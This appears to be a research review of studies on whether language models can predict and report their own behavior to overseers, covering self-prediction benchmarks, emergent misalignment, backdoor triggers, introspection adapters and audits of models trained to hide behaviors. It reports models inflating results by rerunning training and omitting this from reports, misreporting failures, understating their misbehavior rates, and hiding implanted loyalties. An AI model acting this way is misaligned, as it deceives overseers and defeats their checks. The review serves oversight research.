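In an earlier round of these tests, a model misread its own failure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra didn't let them write enough text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

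Sometimes the agent has the relevant information and leaves it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better training method. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved about 15% of that method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

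Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, then reported the inflated results. Their transcripts show that they knew the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. The experiment covers only a few runs, so it can't show how common this is, and it didn't ask the models for probabilities. In these runs, though, the models understood the problem with their results and didn't disclose it in their final reports. Epoch AI's researchers found it by reading the transcripts.

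## Experiments on models predicting their own behavior

An overseer may also want to know how a model will behave, for example whether it will give in to an insistent user or break a rule to please a customer. Researchers can test a model's forecasts of such behavior without an answer key, by comparing them with what the model does. They can also use cross-prediction to check whether an outsider forecasts the behavior just as well.

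### The cross-prediction test

Kadavath and colleagues had compared models' predictions of correctness in this way. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues used the comparison to test whether models have information about their own behavior that outsiders can't learn from examples.

Researchers asked a model about simple properties of a reply it had not yet given. For example, the prompt might ask for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the model had to predict the second character of its answer. If it would answer "Togo", the correct forecast is "o". Other questions asked whether it would give an even number or choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran it on the original prompt to see what it did.

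Without further training, models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model further (finetuned it) on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They finetuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior, then tested how well both predicted that behavior on types of prompts that neither had seen in finetuning. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, both should have done about equally well.

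| Model being predicted | Its own forecasts, before training | Its own forecasts, after training | The other model's forecasts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% correct | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% correct | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could predict it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the advantage was less than one percentage point for the weaker GPT-3.5.

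The models also learned about how often they would give different answers, although the examples gave only their most likely answer to each prompt. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then forecast a 70% probability that the second character of its answer will be "a". On a task of this kind, training on its own behavior reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-trained forecasts were still off by 21.3. The improvement was smaller for Llama's forecasts of other properties.

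In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behavior by training it on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training also changed its answers to other prompts, but included no new examples of forecasts. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. A model that had merely memorized a description of itself should have kept predicting the old behavior. The researchers suggest that the model instead simulates itself, internally working out the start of its answer and then reading off the property it was asked to predict.

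That explanation also fits the failures. The trained models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would require simulating a much longer output. They also failed to detect biases toward particular opinions in their own answers, and training didn't consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

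### Self-prediction without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without finetuning them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its reply, up to the tenth.
- It predicts which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.
- It sees one of its own responses and picks out the question that produced it from five similar ones.
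- It writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). However, the other models had no training on the target model's behavior and no record of it. The result shows that a model has an advantage over another model unfamiliar with its behavior, but one trained on that behavior or given a record of it might predict it just as well. The clue task also did little to distinguish the models, since nearly all of them scored above 90%.

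In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behavior. But they measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes near-certainty that turns out to be wrong. If a model chooses one option 70% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer that gives that option 99% scores about nine times worse than an uninformative 50%. The forecasts may therefore have scored better just because they were less extreme.

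*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a negative result on a different kind of self-prediction. Models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their outputs are) than at estimating that of other models.

### Do explanations help an observer?

A model can also help an overseer predict its behavior by explaining its decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the observer, then predicts the first model's judgment of another patient who differs in at most two features. The observer predicts once with the explanation and once without it.

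If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the study's measure is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, delivers a third of it. For the 18 models, the average share ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

To test whether this required self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the measure above. Other models' explanations gave about 90% of the benefit.

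Even this small advantage may not come from introspection. Another model explaining the target's answer probably describes its own reasons for giving that answer, which may differ from the target's. It also had no record from which to learn how the target tends to behave. Some of the models could also draw on their written reasoning, although the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

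Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so an overseer who relied on the stated principle would have confidently predicted the wrong action.

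### An outsider with the same training

Two studies gave the outside model the same training as the target, as Binder and colleagues had done, and reached opposite results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) planted hints such as "Hint: B" in multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer. A model trained to predict itself generally did better than a different model trained to predict it.

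The same study trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Descriptions from Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, matched the existing ones about as well as Llama-3.1-8B's own did (77 versus 76 out of 100), while the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70. So at least for internal features, the advantage may come from being similar to the target model rather than from being that model.

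*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behavior. An investigating model searched responses to real users' prompts for odd behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

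The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behavior. The answer was "yes" if the edit shifted the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it shifted the rate by at most 15. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions about themselves and about each other, using about 24,000 examples each time. On roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new questions about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself.

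Training improved the forecasts. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to almost every question about whether removing a hint would change its answer. After training on the broader questions, it could often identify the hints that had affected its answer, even though the training included no hints. But on new questions about prompt edits, the trained models only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and worked only from the transcript.

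Karvonen and colleagues also gave outside predictors three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. So even if the model's internal activity contains information about the cause, that information is hard to extract.

The researchers aren't sure why they found no self-advantage when Li and colleagues found one with the same two models. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had also found none in a test with hints, using GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Alternatively, a model may have to learn the general pattern of its behavior before any inside information helps, and learning that pattern would take more examples when the questions are more varied.

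### Predicting how often a model misbehaves

An overseer often cares more about how frequently a model does something than about a single reply. Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of these rates on nine evaluations. Seven cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, factual knowledge, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, and extreme actions such as blackmail. The other two use simulated airline customer service and record how often the model breaks policy or hands the customer to a human.

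Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is an academic subject, and the outcome is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. The main score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in line with each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Like AUROC, it does not measure whether all of the forecasts are too high or too low. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition scores 0.

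Random error in the measured rates limits how well even a perfect forecaster could do. Suppose a model gives in 20% of the time, and researchers measure this with 20 questions per subject. The measured rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. If the true rates also vary by about 9 points between subjects, half of the variance in the measured rates is noise, and perfect forecasts would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this maximum correlation for each combination of model and evaluation, and dropped combinations where it was below 0.71 or where the model never showed the behavior, leaving 93 of 108.

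The 12 entries are six small or midsize models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each frontier model appears twice, once with reasoning and once without.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
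| The model, shown its rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown those same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same items, but about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves from the same items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates, averaged | 0.53 |

Showing the models the test items helped, but asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, and the results rule out an advantage of more than about 0.03 from asking about "you".

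The higher figure for other models' forecasts may come partly from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison takes one model's forecasts at a time. These forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior. Models were also no better at interpreting their own record than another model's.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a similar pattern in people in 1977. Subjects guessed which words had influenced their answers to later questions. Their guesses were unrelated to the words' real effects but closely matched the guesses of outside observers. Subjects and observers seemed to rely on the same general theory of how minds work. Blandfort and Pawar think language models likewise rely on a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

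The 0.53 in the last row is a different kind of benchmark because it uses other models' measured results on the same test. It mainly shows how much of the behavior is shared across models, and a model can score below it and still know something about itself. In the knowledge test, only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to the individual model, so there was little self-knowledge to find. In the airline policy test, about 97% was specific to the model. Other models' results did not help predict behavior there (−0.09), but the models' own forecasts were also poor, scoring 0.01 from a description and 0.11 from the items. That test covered only seven conditions. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so their forecasts may have failed because long conversations are hard to predict.

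After the researchers removed what other models' behavior could explain, the forecasts based on exact items still had a weak correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behavior, mostly from the bias and pushback tests. This could be a sign of self-knowledge, but the model could also have achieved it by reading the items carefully.

Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

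### Flattering bias

Models gave more favorable forecasts when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their forecasts about themselves were 15 percentage points lower when based on a description and 9 points lower when based on the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they were 7 and 2 points higher, respectively. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate their rates.

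A model's flattering forecast of its own behavior can be more accurate than its forecast for AI agents in general. When models were asked from a description how often they would choose a wrong answer for extra points, they underestimated their own rates by an average of 2 percentage points, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. On the test of misuse under pressure, the self-forecasts were less accurate, at 42 points too low compared with 35 points too low for the general forecasts.

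Asking a model about itself seems to prompt a different kind of answer than asking about a typical assistant. The model often states a policy for itself, such as "I would not", and forecasts exactly 0%, but estimates a frequency for the typical assistant. In 27% of paired answers to the same items, the self-forecast was zero and the general forecast was higher, while the reverse occurred in 3%. More detail in the question can make the denial stronger. One Gemini model's average forecast for choosing wrong answers dropped from 75% to 0% once the question spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

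These denials could hide knowledge that the model has. Blandfort and Pawar looked for it with a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which the model reports how many items on a list apply to it but not which ones. The resulting estimates were unrelated to behavior. A prompt in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced informative forecasts of misuse from Llama 4 Maverick (a correlation of about 0.47), but not from the other models they tried. The researchers conclude that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

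Recalibration can't show which conditions are riskier if a model forecasts 0% in all of them. The size of the bias also varied widely between behaviors, so a correction that works for one may be badly wrong for another.

### Why finetuning moved the target

Since models can learn to predict single replies, Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four open-weight models about their general habits. They used questions that can be worded so that either "yes" or "no" affirms a given behavior. For each category of behavior, they measured how much more often a model affirmed the behavior when doing so meant answering "yes". This tendency differs considerably between models. They then trained each model on its own rates of saying "yes" to groups of these questions.

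All four models became better at predicting this tendency in categories they hadn't trained on. But the training also changed the tendency, by about 5 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. The trained Llama's predictions therefore partly described its behavior before training. Another round of training could use examples of the new behavior, but it might change the behavior again. The examples match the trained model only once training no longer changes the behavior.

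Training can also make a model's self-forecasts look better by making it behave more like other models. On the bias test, training raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior by 0.22. Forecasts based on other models' behavior, made without asking Llama anything, improved by 0.13. More than half of the gain may therefore come from this shift in Llama's behavior.

The level of detail in the training examples also mattered. When the researchers repeated Binder and colleagues' training, Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single replies rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that a model predicting its next reply can begin to compute that reply and read off the answer. On their account, its rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations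 isn't part of any single computation, so training can teach that rate only as a fact about a particular set of situations.

Developers may be able to limit the change in behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original outputs on ordinary prompts. Its behavior stayed almost the same, so its forecasts still described nearly the original model. The penalty did not make the forecasts more accurate, which is what one would expect if they never relied on inside information.

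### When a questionnaire does predict behavior

Psychologists have long known that broad personality traits predict people's specific actions poorly, with correlations of at most about 0.2. Asking people about a particular intention works better, with a correlation of about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 11 language models. One questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness. The other asked about specific intentions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game.

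Researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and system prompts, and checked whether its questionnaire answers and its behavior varied together. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior across three tasks: 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for yielding to social pressure and 0.22 for the card game. The personality traits predicted almost nothing. Averaged over all the tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

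In a fourth task, on implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it tended to produce more of them. An overseer who knew this could still use the answers by treating a stronger stated intention as a sign of more stereotyping.

In a shared conversation, the questionnaire can itself influence what the model does next. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, so they repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, as they would usually be in practice. The link between questionnaire answers and behavior held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for yielding to social pressure. Implicit bias was almost the same in every conversation, which suggests that it was set by training, while yielding to pressure depended on the immediate context. Giving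 the models detailed personas made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but not their behavior.

These correlations show that answers to specific questions can contain information about behavior. The study didn't test whether an outsider could predict the same variation from the same settings, so the information may not be private.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Training | What the outsider has | Self-advantage |
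|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short reply | Yes | The same number of examples | 13 to 17 points of accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Li and colleagues | Whether removing a hint changes an answer | Yes | The same training | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether a prompt edit changes a behavior | Yes | The same training | None found |
| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices and earlier prompts | No | No record of the model | Yes, on average |
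| Mayne and colleagues | Its reasons for one answer | No | The same question and answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of the possible gain |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates across many situations | No | The same test items | 0.02 in correlation, not distinguishable from chance |

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. The two that found an advantage without training compared the model with outsiders that knew little or nothing about its past behavior, so an outsider with a good record might have done just as well. Binder and colleagues' result is stronger, because their outsider had thousands of examples and had stopped improving. Blandfort and Pawar argue that other models' measured behavior is an even tougher baseline, but it is most useful for behavior that models share.

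How well a model predicts its own behavior also depends on the type of behavior. The best evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who repeated the earlier training and found that the same Llama model became much better at predicting single replies but not at predicting its general tendencies. Differences between models or training methods can't explain that contrast. Length probably matters too, since even the trained models in the original study couldn't predict features of a story.

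Differences in training explain less of the disagreement between these studies. Binder and colleagues' models were poor at predicting themselves before training, which agrees with the weak self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar found. But Karvonen and colleagues' models had extensive training and still predicted themselves no better than outsiders did. Their disagreement with Li and colleagues remains unexplained. They suggest that broader tasks need more training, which an experiment could test by varying only the range of questions and the number of examples.

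Models show the clearest self-advantage in predicting details such as the second character of their reply to a known prompt, but an overseer rarely needs such a forecast because they can simply run the model. Forecasts would be more valuable for long interactions that are hard to stage, or for behavior so rare that measuring it takes thousands of trials. In those cases, what an overseer needs to know is closer to the model's general tendencies. For predicting such tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar found that a question about AI agents in general worked as well as a question about the model itself.

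## Self-reports from models whose training is known

In the previous section's experiments, researchers had to measure a model's habits before grading its forecasts. They can instead create a habit by finetuning a model on examples of a trait, such as a taste for risk, and then ask the model about itself. The finetuning examples show the trait without naming it, and the questions contain no examples, so a correct answer has to come from what the finetuning changed in the model.

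Knowing how a model was trained also helps to separate self-knowledge from the general theory of AI assistants that, according to Blandfort and Pawar, models rely on. A model finetuned to gamble is not a typical assistant. If it answers that it prefers risk, while the original model answers that it prefers safety, the finetuning must have caused the difference.

### What models can state unaided

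Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Tell me about yourself*. They trained some models to prefer gambles to guaranteed payments and others to write code with security holes. A third group learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other person to say a secret word without saying it first or letting them guess what it is. Afterward, the models could describe these policies. Models trained on insecure code, for example, described their code as insecure.

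In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments on open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The gambling model's answers matched its training every time, and the coding model's matched 82% of the time. For the game, answers matched 72% of the time with one secret word and 68% with another.

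The same researchers then replaced the finetuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. A single vector produced matching answers about code 87% of the time. This suggests a simple explanation that doesn't involve self-observation. If training pushes all of the model's processing toward the idea of risk, the same push makes it choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked about its preferences. An overseer can use such an answer only while the push affects both the behavior and the self-description. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were also nearly unrelated, so there was no sign of a general ability to self-report.

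Betley and colleagues' models had more trouble reporting backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes correctly report that they had a backdoor, but by default couldn't state the trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) says later work found that unaided self-reports are severely limited for behaviors behind narrow triggers. That fits the explanation above, because a push that appears only with the trigger is absent when the overseer asks.

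### Self-ratings before and after realignment

Finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) induced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by finetuning them on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then "realigned" each model by finetuning it again with correct answers or secure code.

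At each stage, they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten responses to each, and had a judge model score the most harmful one from 1 to 5. They also asked the model to describe itself using pairs of traits such as aligned or misaligned, good or evil, and honest or dishonest. They asked in four ways, including an indirect one in which the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits. They averaged the answers into a self-rating from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

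On average, the self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after misalignment and fell to 0.19 after realignment. Measured harmfulness also rose, from 1.30 to 3.21, then fell to 2.35. The self-ratings overstated the recovery, since realignment reversed about 70% of the rise in self-rating but only 45% of the rise in harmfulness. The table shows each model's scores before finetuning, after misalignment and after realignment.

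| Finetuning data | Model | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | Self-rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | GPT-4.1 | 1.29, 4.20, 1.72 | 0.01, 0.69, 0.06 |
| Trivia | GPT-4.1 mini | 1.32, 3.39, 3.09 | 0.02, 0.67, 0.26 |
| Trivia | GPT-4.1 nano | 1.27, 3.93, 3.38 | 0.09, 0.65, 0.14 |
| Code | GPT-4.1 | 1.29, 2.66, 1.70 | 0.01, 0.51, 0.14 |
| Code | GPT-4.1 mini | 1.32, 3.23, 2.28 | 0.02, 0.28, 0.29 |
| Code | GPT-4.1 nano | 1.27, 1.85, 1.94 | 0.09, 0.35, 0.23 |

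The largest model's self-ratings matched its behavior well in both cases. But after realignment on trivia, GPT-4.1 nano's self-rating was almost back to its original level, while the model was still nearly as harmful as it had been before realignment. An overseer who used the rating to check whether the realignment had worked would have approved a harmful model. GPT-4.1 mini's rating had the opposite error after training on code, because it didn't fall at all when the model improved.

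Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found larger failures with another model, Qwen 2.5 32B. They trained six misaligned versions of it, each on a different dataset, and had each version choose whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system matched it better. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports picked the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned one every time. Yet in ten attempts at each test prompt, the versions trained on bad legal advice and bad security advice responded harmfully at least once to more than 90% of the prompts, about the same rate as the versions that picked the misaligned description.

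If half of harmful models pick the aligned description, then picking it is only weak evidence that a model is harmless, even if every harmless model picks it too. It only halves the odds that a model is harmful, so an overseer who started with a 25% estimate of harm would lower it to 14%. Graded ratings were somewhat more informative. The three versions that identified as aligned rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so an overseer who compared ratings before and after finetuning would have seen a change.

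The versions also differed in which responses they identified as their own. Given a choice between a response it had actually produced and a substitute, the insecure-code version picked its own harmless responses 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14% of the time. The financial version picked its own harmful responses 99% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the admissions may come from playing a malicious character, who would describe itself as malicious, rather than from access to internal states. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the internal directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly unrelated, so training could shift one without the other.

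### Training a model to report

Models' unaided reports are weakest for behaviors with triggers, so Kutsyk and Zieliński trained models to report such behaviors. They used seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behavior. One switches to French when the prompt contains a special token, and another adds poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. An eighth version, finetuned on ordinary human-written answers, served as a control.

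For each version, the researchers recorded its activations on prompts from its finetuning data and on ordinary prompts. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction that represents what the finetuning taught. They then trained an adapter, a small removable addition to the model's weights, that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. This could make the model perform the finetuned behavior, for instance by answering in French, so another part of the training keeps it describing the behavior in English.

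*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest alternative, a single introspection adapter trained on hundreds of models with known implanted behaviors. An overseer can attach it to any new model finetuned from the same original model. The adapter needs no finetuning data from the new model, but it may not work on behaviors unlike those it was trained on.

Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behavior. The average hit rate was 0.66 with their adapter and 0.39 with the introspection adapter. The introspection adapter's hit rate also varied widely, from 1.00 on a version that inserts French phrases into English answers to 0.00 on the one that switches to French.

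A hit rate that counts a success when any of five answers is right will usually be higher than the share of individual answers that are right. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being right, the hit rate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With the new adapter, 29% of all answers described a distinctive behavior that didn't match the real one, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. Independent raters found a smaller difference, with 1.3 to 1.7 times as many invented behaviors from the introspection adapter. An overseer who doesn't already know which reported behaviors are real has to test each one.

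The control doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm about a clean model, because its hit rate measures how often the model mentioned giving thorough answers, the one mild habit its finetuning reinforced. This rate was 0.72 with the new adapter, 0.55 with no adapter and 0.36 with the introspection adapter. The introspection adapter's wrong answers on the control were mostly invented quirks. Even correct reports often included an invented trigger. For example, a model might correctly report that it switches to French, but wrongly add that it does so when the user greets it in Spanish.

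One result suggests that the new adapter's reports reflect the model as well as the finetuning data used to train the adapter. If they reflected only the data, they might add nothing, because an overseer could read the data directly. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages of the French-switching version's finetuning, using the same data throughout. At the first two stages, when the model responded to the trigger weakly or not at all, the hit rate was at most 0.08. It rose above 0.50 once the model had learned the behavior.

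The reports can also go beyond the examples in the data. One version was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions but became untruthful more generally. The automatic judge classified 420 of its 500 answers as describing that general tendency, though raters accepted only about 30% of such classifications across the study. A careful reader of the training data might have predicted the wider effect too, but the study used another adapter as its comparison, not such a reader.

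### Forecasting what training will do

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests such guesses with a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about 17 target models, 32 finetuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks for the probability that finetuning a given model on a given dataset will increase the rate of a given failure by more than harmless finetuning would. To get the answers, the researchers finetuned the models and tested them on multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option.

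The five most capable target models and some of the datasets were kept for the final test, which had 426 questions. The failure became more common in about 22% of those questions.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.45 |
| Best of the prompted frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.65 |
| An open-weight model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.79 |
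| A statistical model of the same four signals | 0.80 |

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability, combines the four signals. A language model produces two of them by reading the dataset and scoring how deliberately it promotes the failure in question and how strongly it promotes misbehavior of any kind. The other two are how often that failure became more common in earlier finetuning runs and how often the target model chose the misaligned option before finetuning.

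Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for a constant forecast of 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well with the same signals, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. An overseer could fix much of that by recalibrating Sol's forecasts.

The target models' self-forecasts scored below chance, with an AUROC of 0.448, but not far enough below to conclude that an overseer should reverse them. With about 94 positive cases out of 426, the score is roughly one and a half standard errors below 0.5. It is safer to conclude that the self-forecasts contained no usable information. Chen and colleagues add that the target models were weaker than the frontier models they tested, so the poor result may reflect weak forecasting in general rather than a specific lack of self-knowledge.

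Self-knowledge also could have helped only a little in this test, because the dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model did, and a target's misaligned answers before finetuning were a poor predictor alone (AUROC 0.41). A fairer test would use only datasets that affect some models and not others, similar to how an earlier experiment compared probes on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed.

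In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about side effects. They finetuned three models to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the other traits changed. Some changes were hard to foresee. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience made it more inclined to preserve itself.

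The models' forecasts of their own side effects had a correlation of 0.24 with the measured ones. Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35 with a single set of forecasts for all three models, so it can't have used anything specific to one of them. Assuming that a finetuning run would have the same side effects as the model's other runs gave 0.58. The best predictor was the result of the same finetuning on the other two models, at 0.71. An overseer who wants to know what a dataset will do to a model should therefore try it on another model and measure the result before asking the model itself.

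### Traits that nobody implanted

Implanted traits are probably easier to report than most of the traits an overseer worries about. Researchers make them strong and distinctive, and usually add them with a short round of finetuning at the end of training. A model's ordinary habits develop over its whole training, and there may be no earlier version of the model without them for comparison.

Emergently misaligned models are a partial exception, since nobody trained them to be harmful in general. The large GPT-4.1's ratings show that a model's self-description can reflect an unplanned trait like this, but half of the Qwen versions identified themselves as aligned.

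Shenoy and colleagues tested whether it matters when a trait arises, using two models with hidden behaviors that the models never admitted when questioned. The adapter got the models to describe the behavior in 22% and 26% of answers when the behavior was added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when it was already in the model on which they built the adapter. The adapter learns to report how a finetuned model differs from the original, so it has less of a difference to report when the original also has the trait.

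They also tried the adapter on a model that another team had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's outputs during training. With the adapter, 16 of the model's 52 implanted behaviors appeared in its self-reports, up from 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias the model had picked up without direct training. The self-reports never included the aim behind all the behaviors, which was to get high scores.

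Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to report on itself can change the behavior it reports. Training an adapter partly avoids this because the overseer can remove it after the questioning, leaving the original weights unchanged. Kutsyk and Zieliński, like Chen and colleagues, studied only models finetuned to imitate examples. Their findings may not carry over to models that developers also train with reinforcement learning, which may produce traits that leave a less clear direction in the model's activations.

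### Models that deny their traits

A model may also have a trait and deny it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model using various tools. Shenoy and colleagues allowed the investigator ten guesses per model. It found the behavior in 59% of cases with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best of the other tools that examine a model's internals. Kutsyk and Zieliński did not run their adapter on this benchmark.

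The audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had created the models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that behaviors taught through synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those taught through demonstrations, and that better training against confession made the audits harder. A method's success rate on implanted behaviors therefore may not hold for behaviors that arise in other ways.

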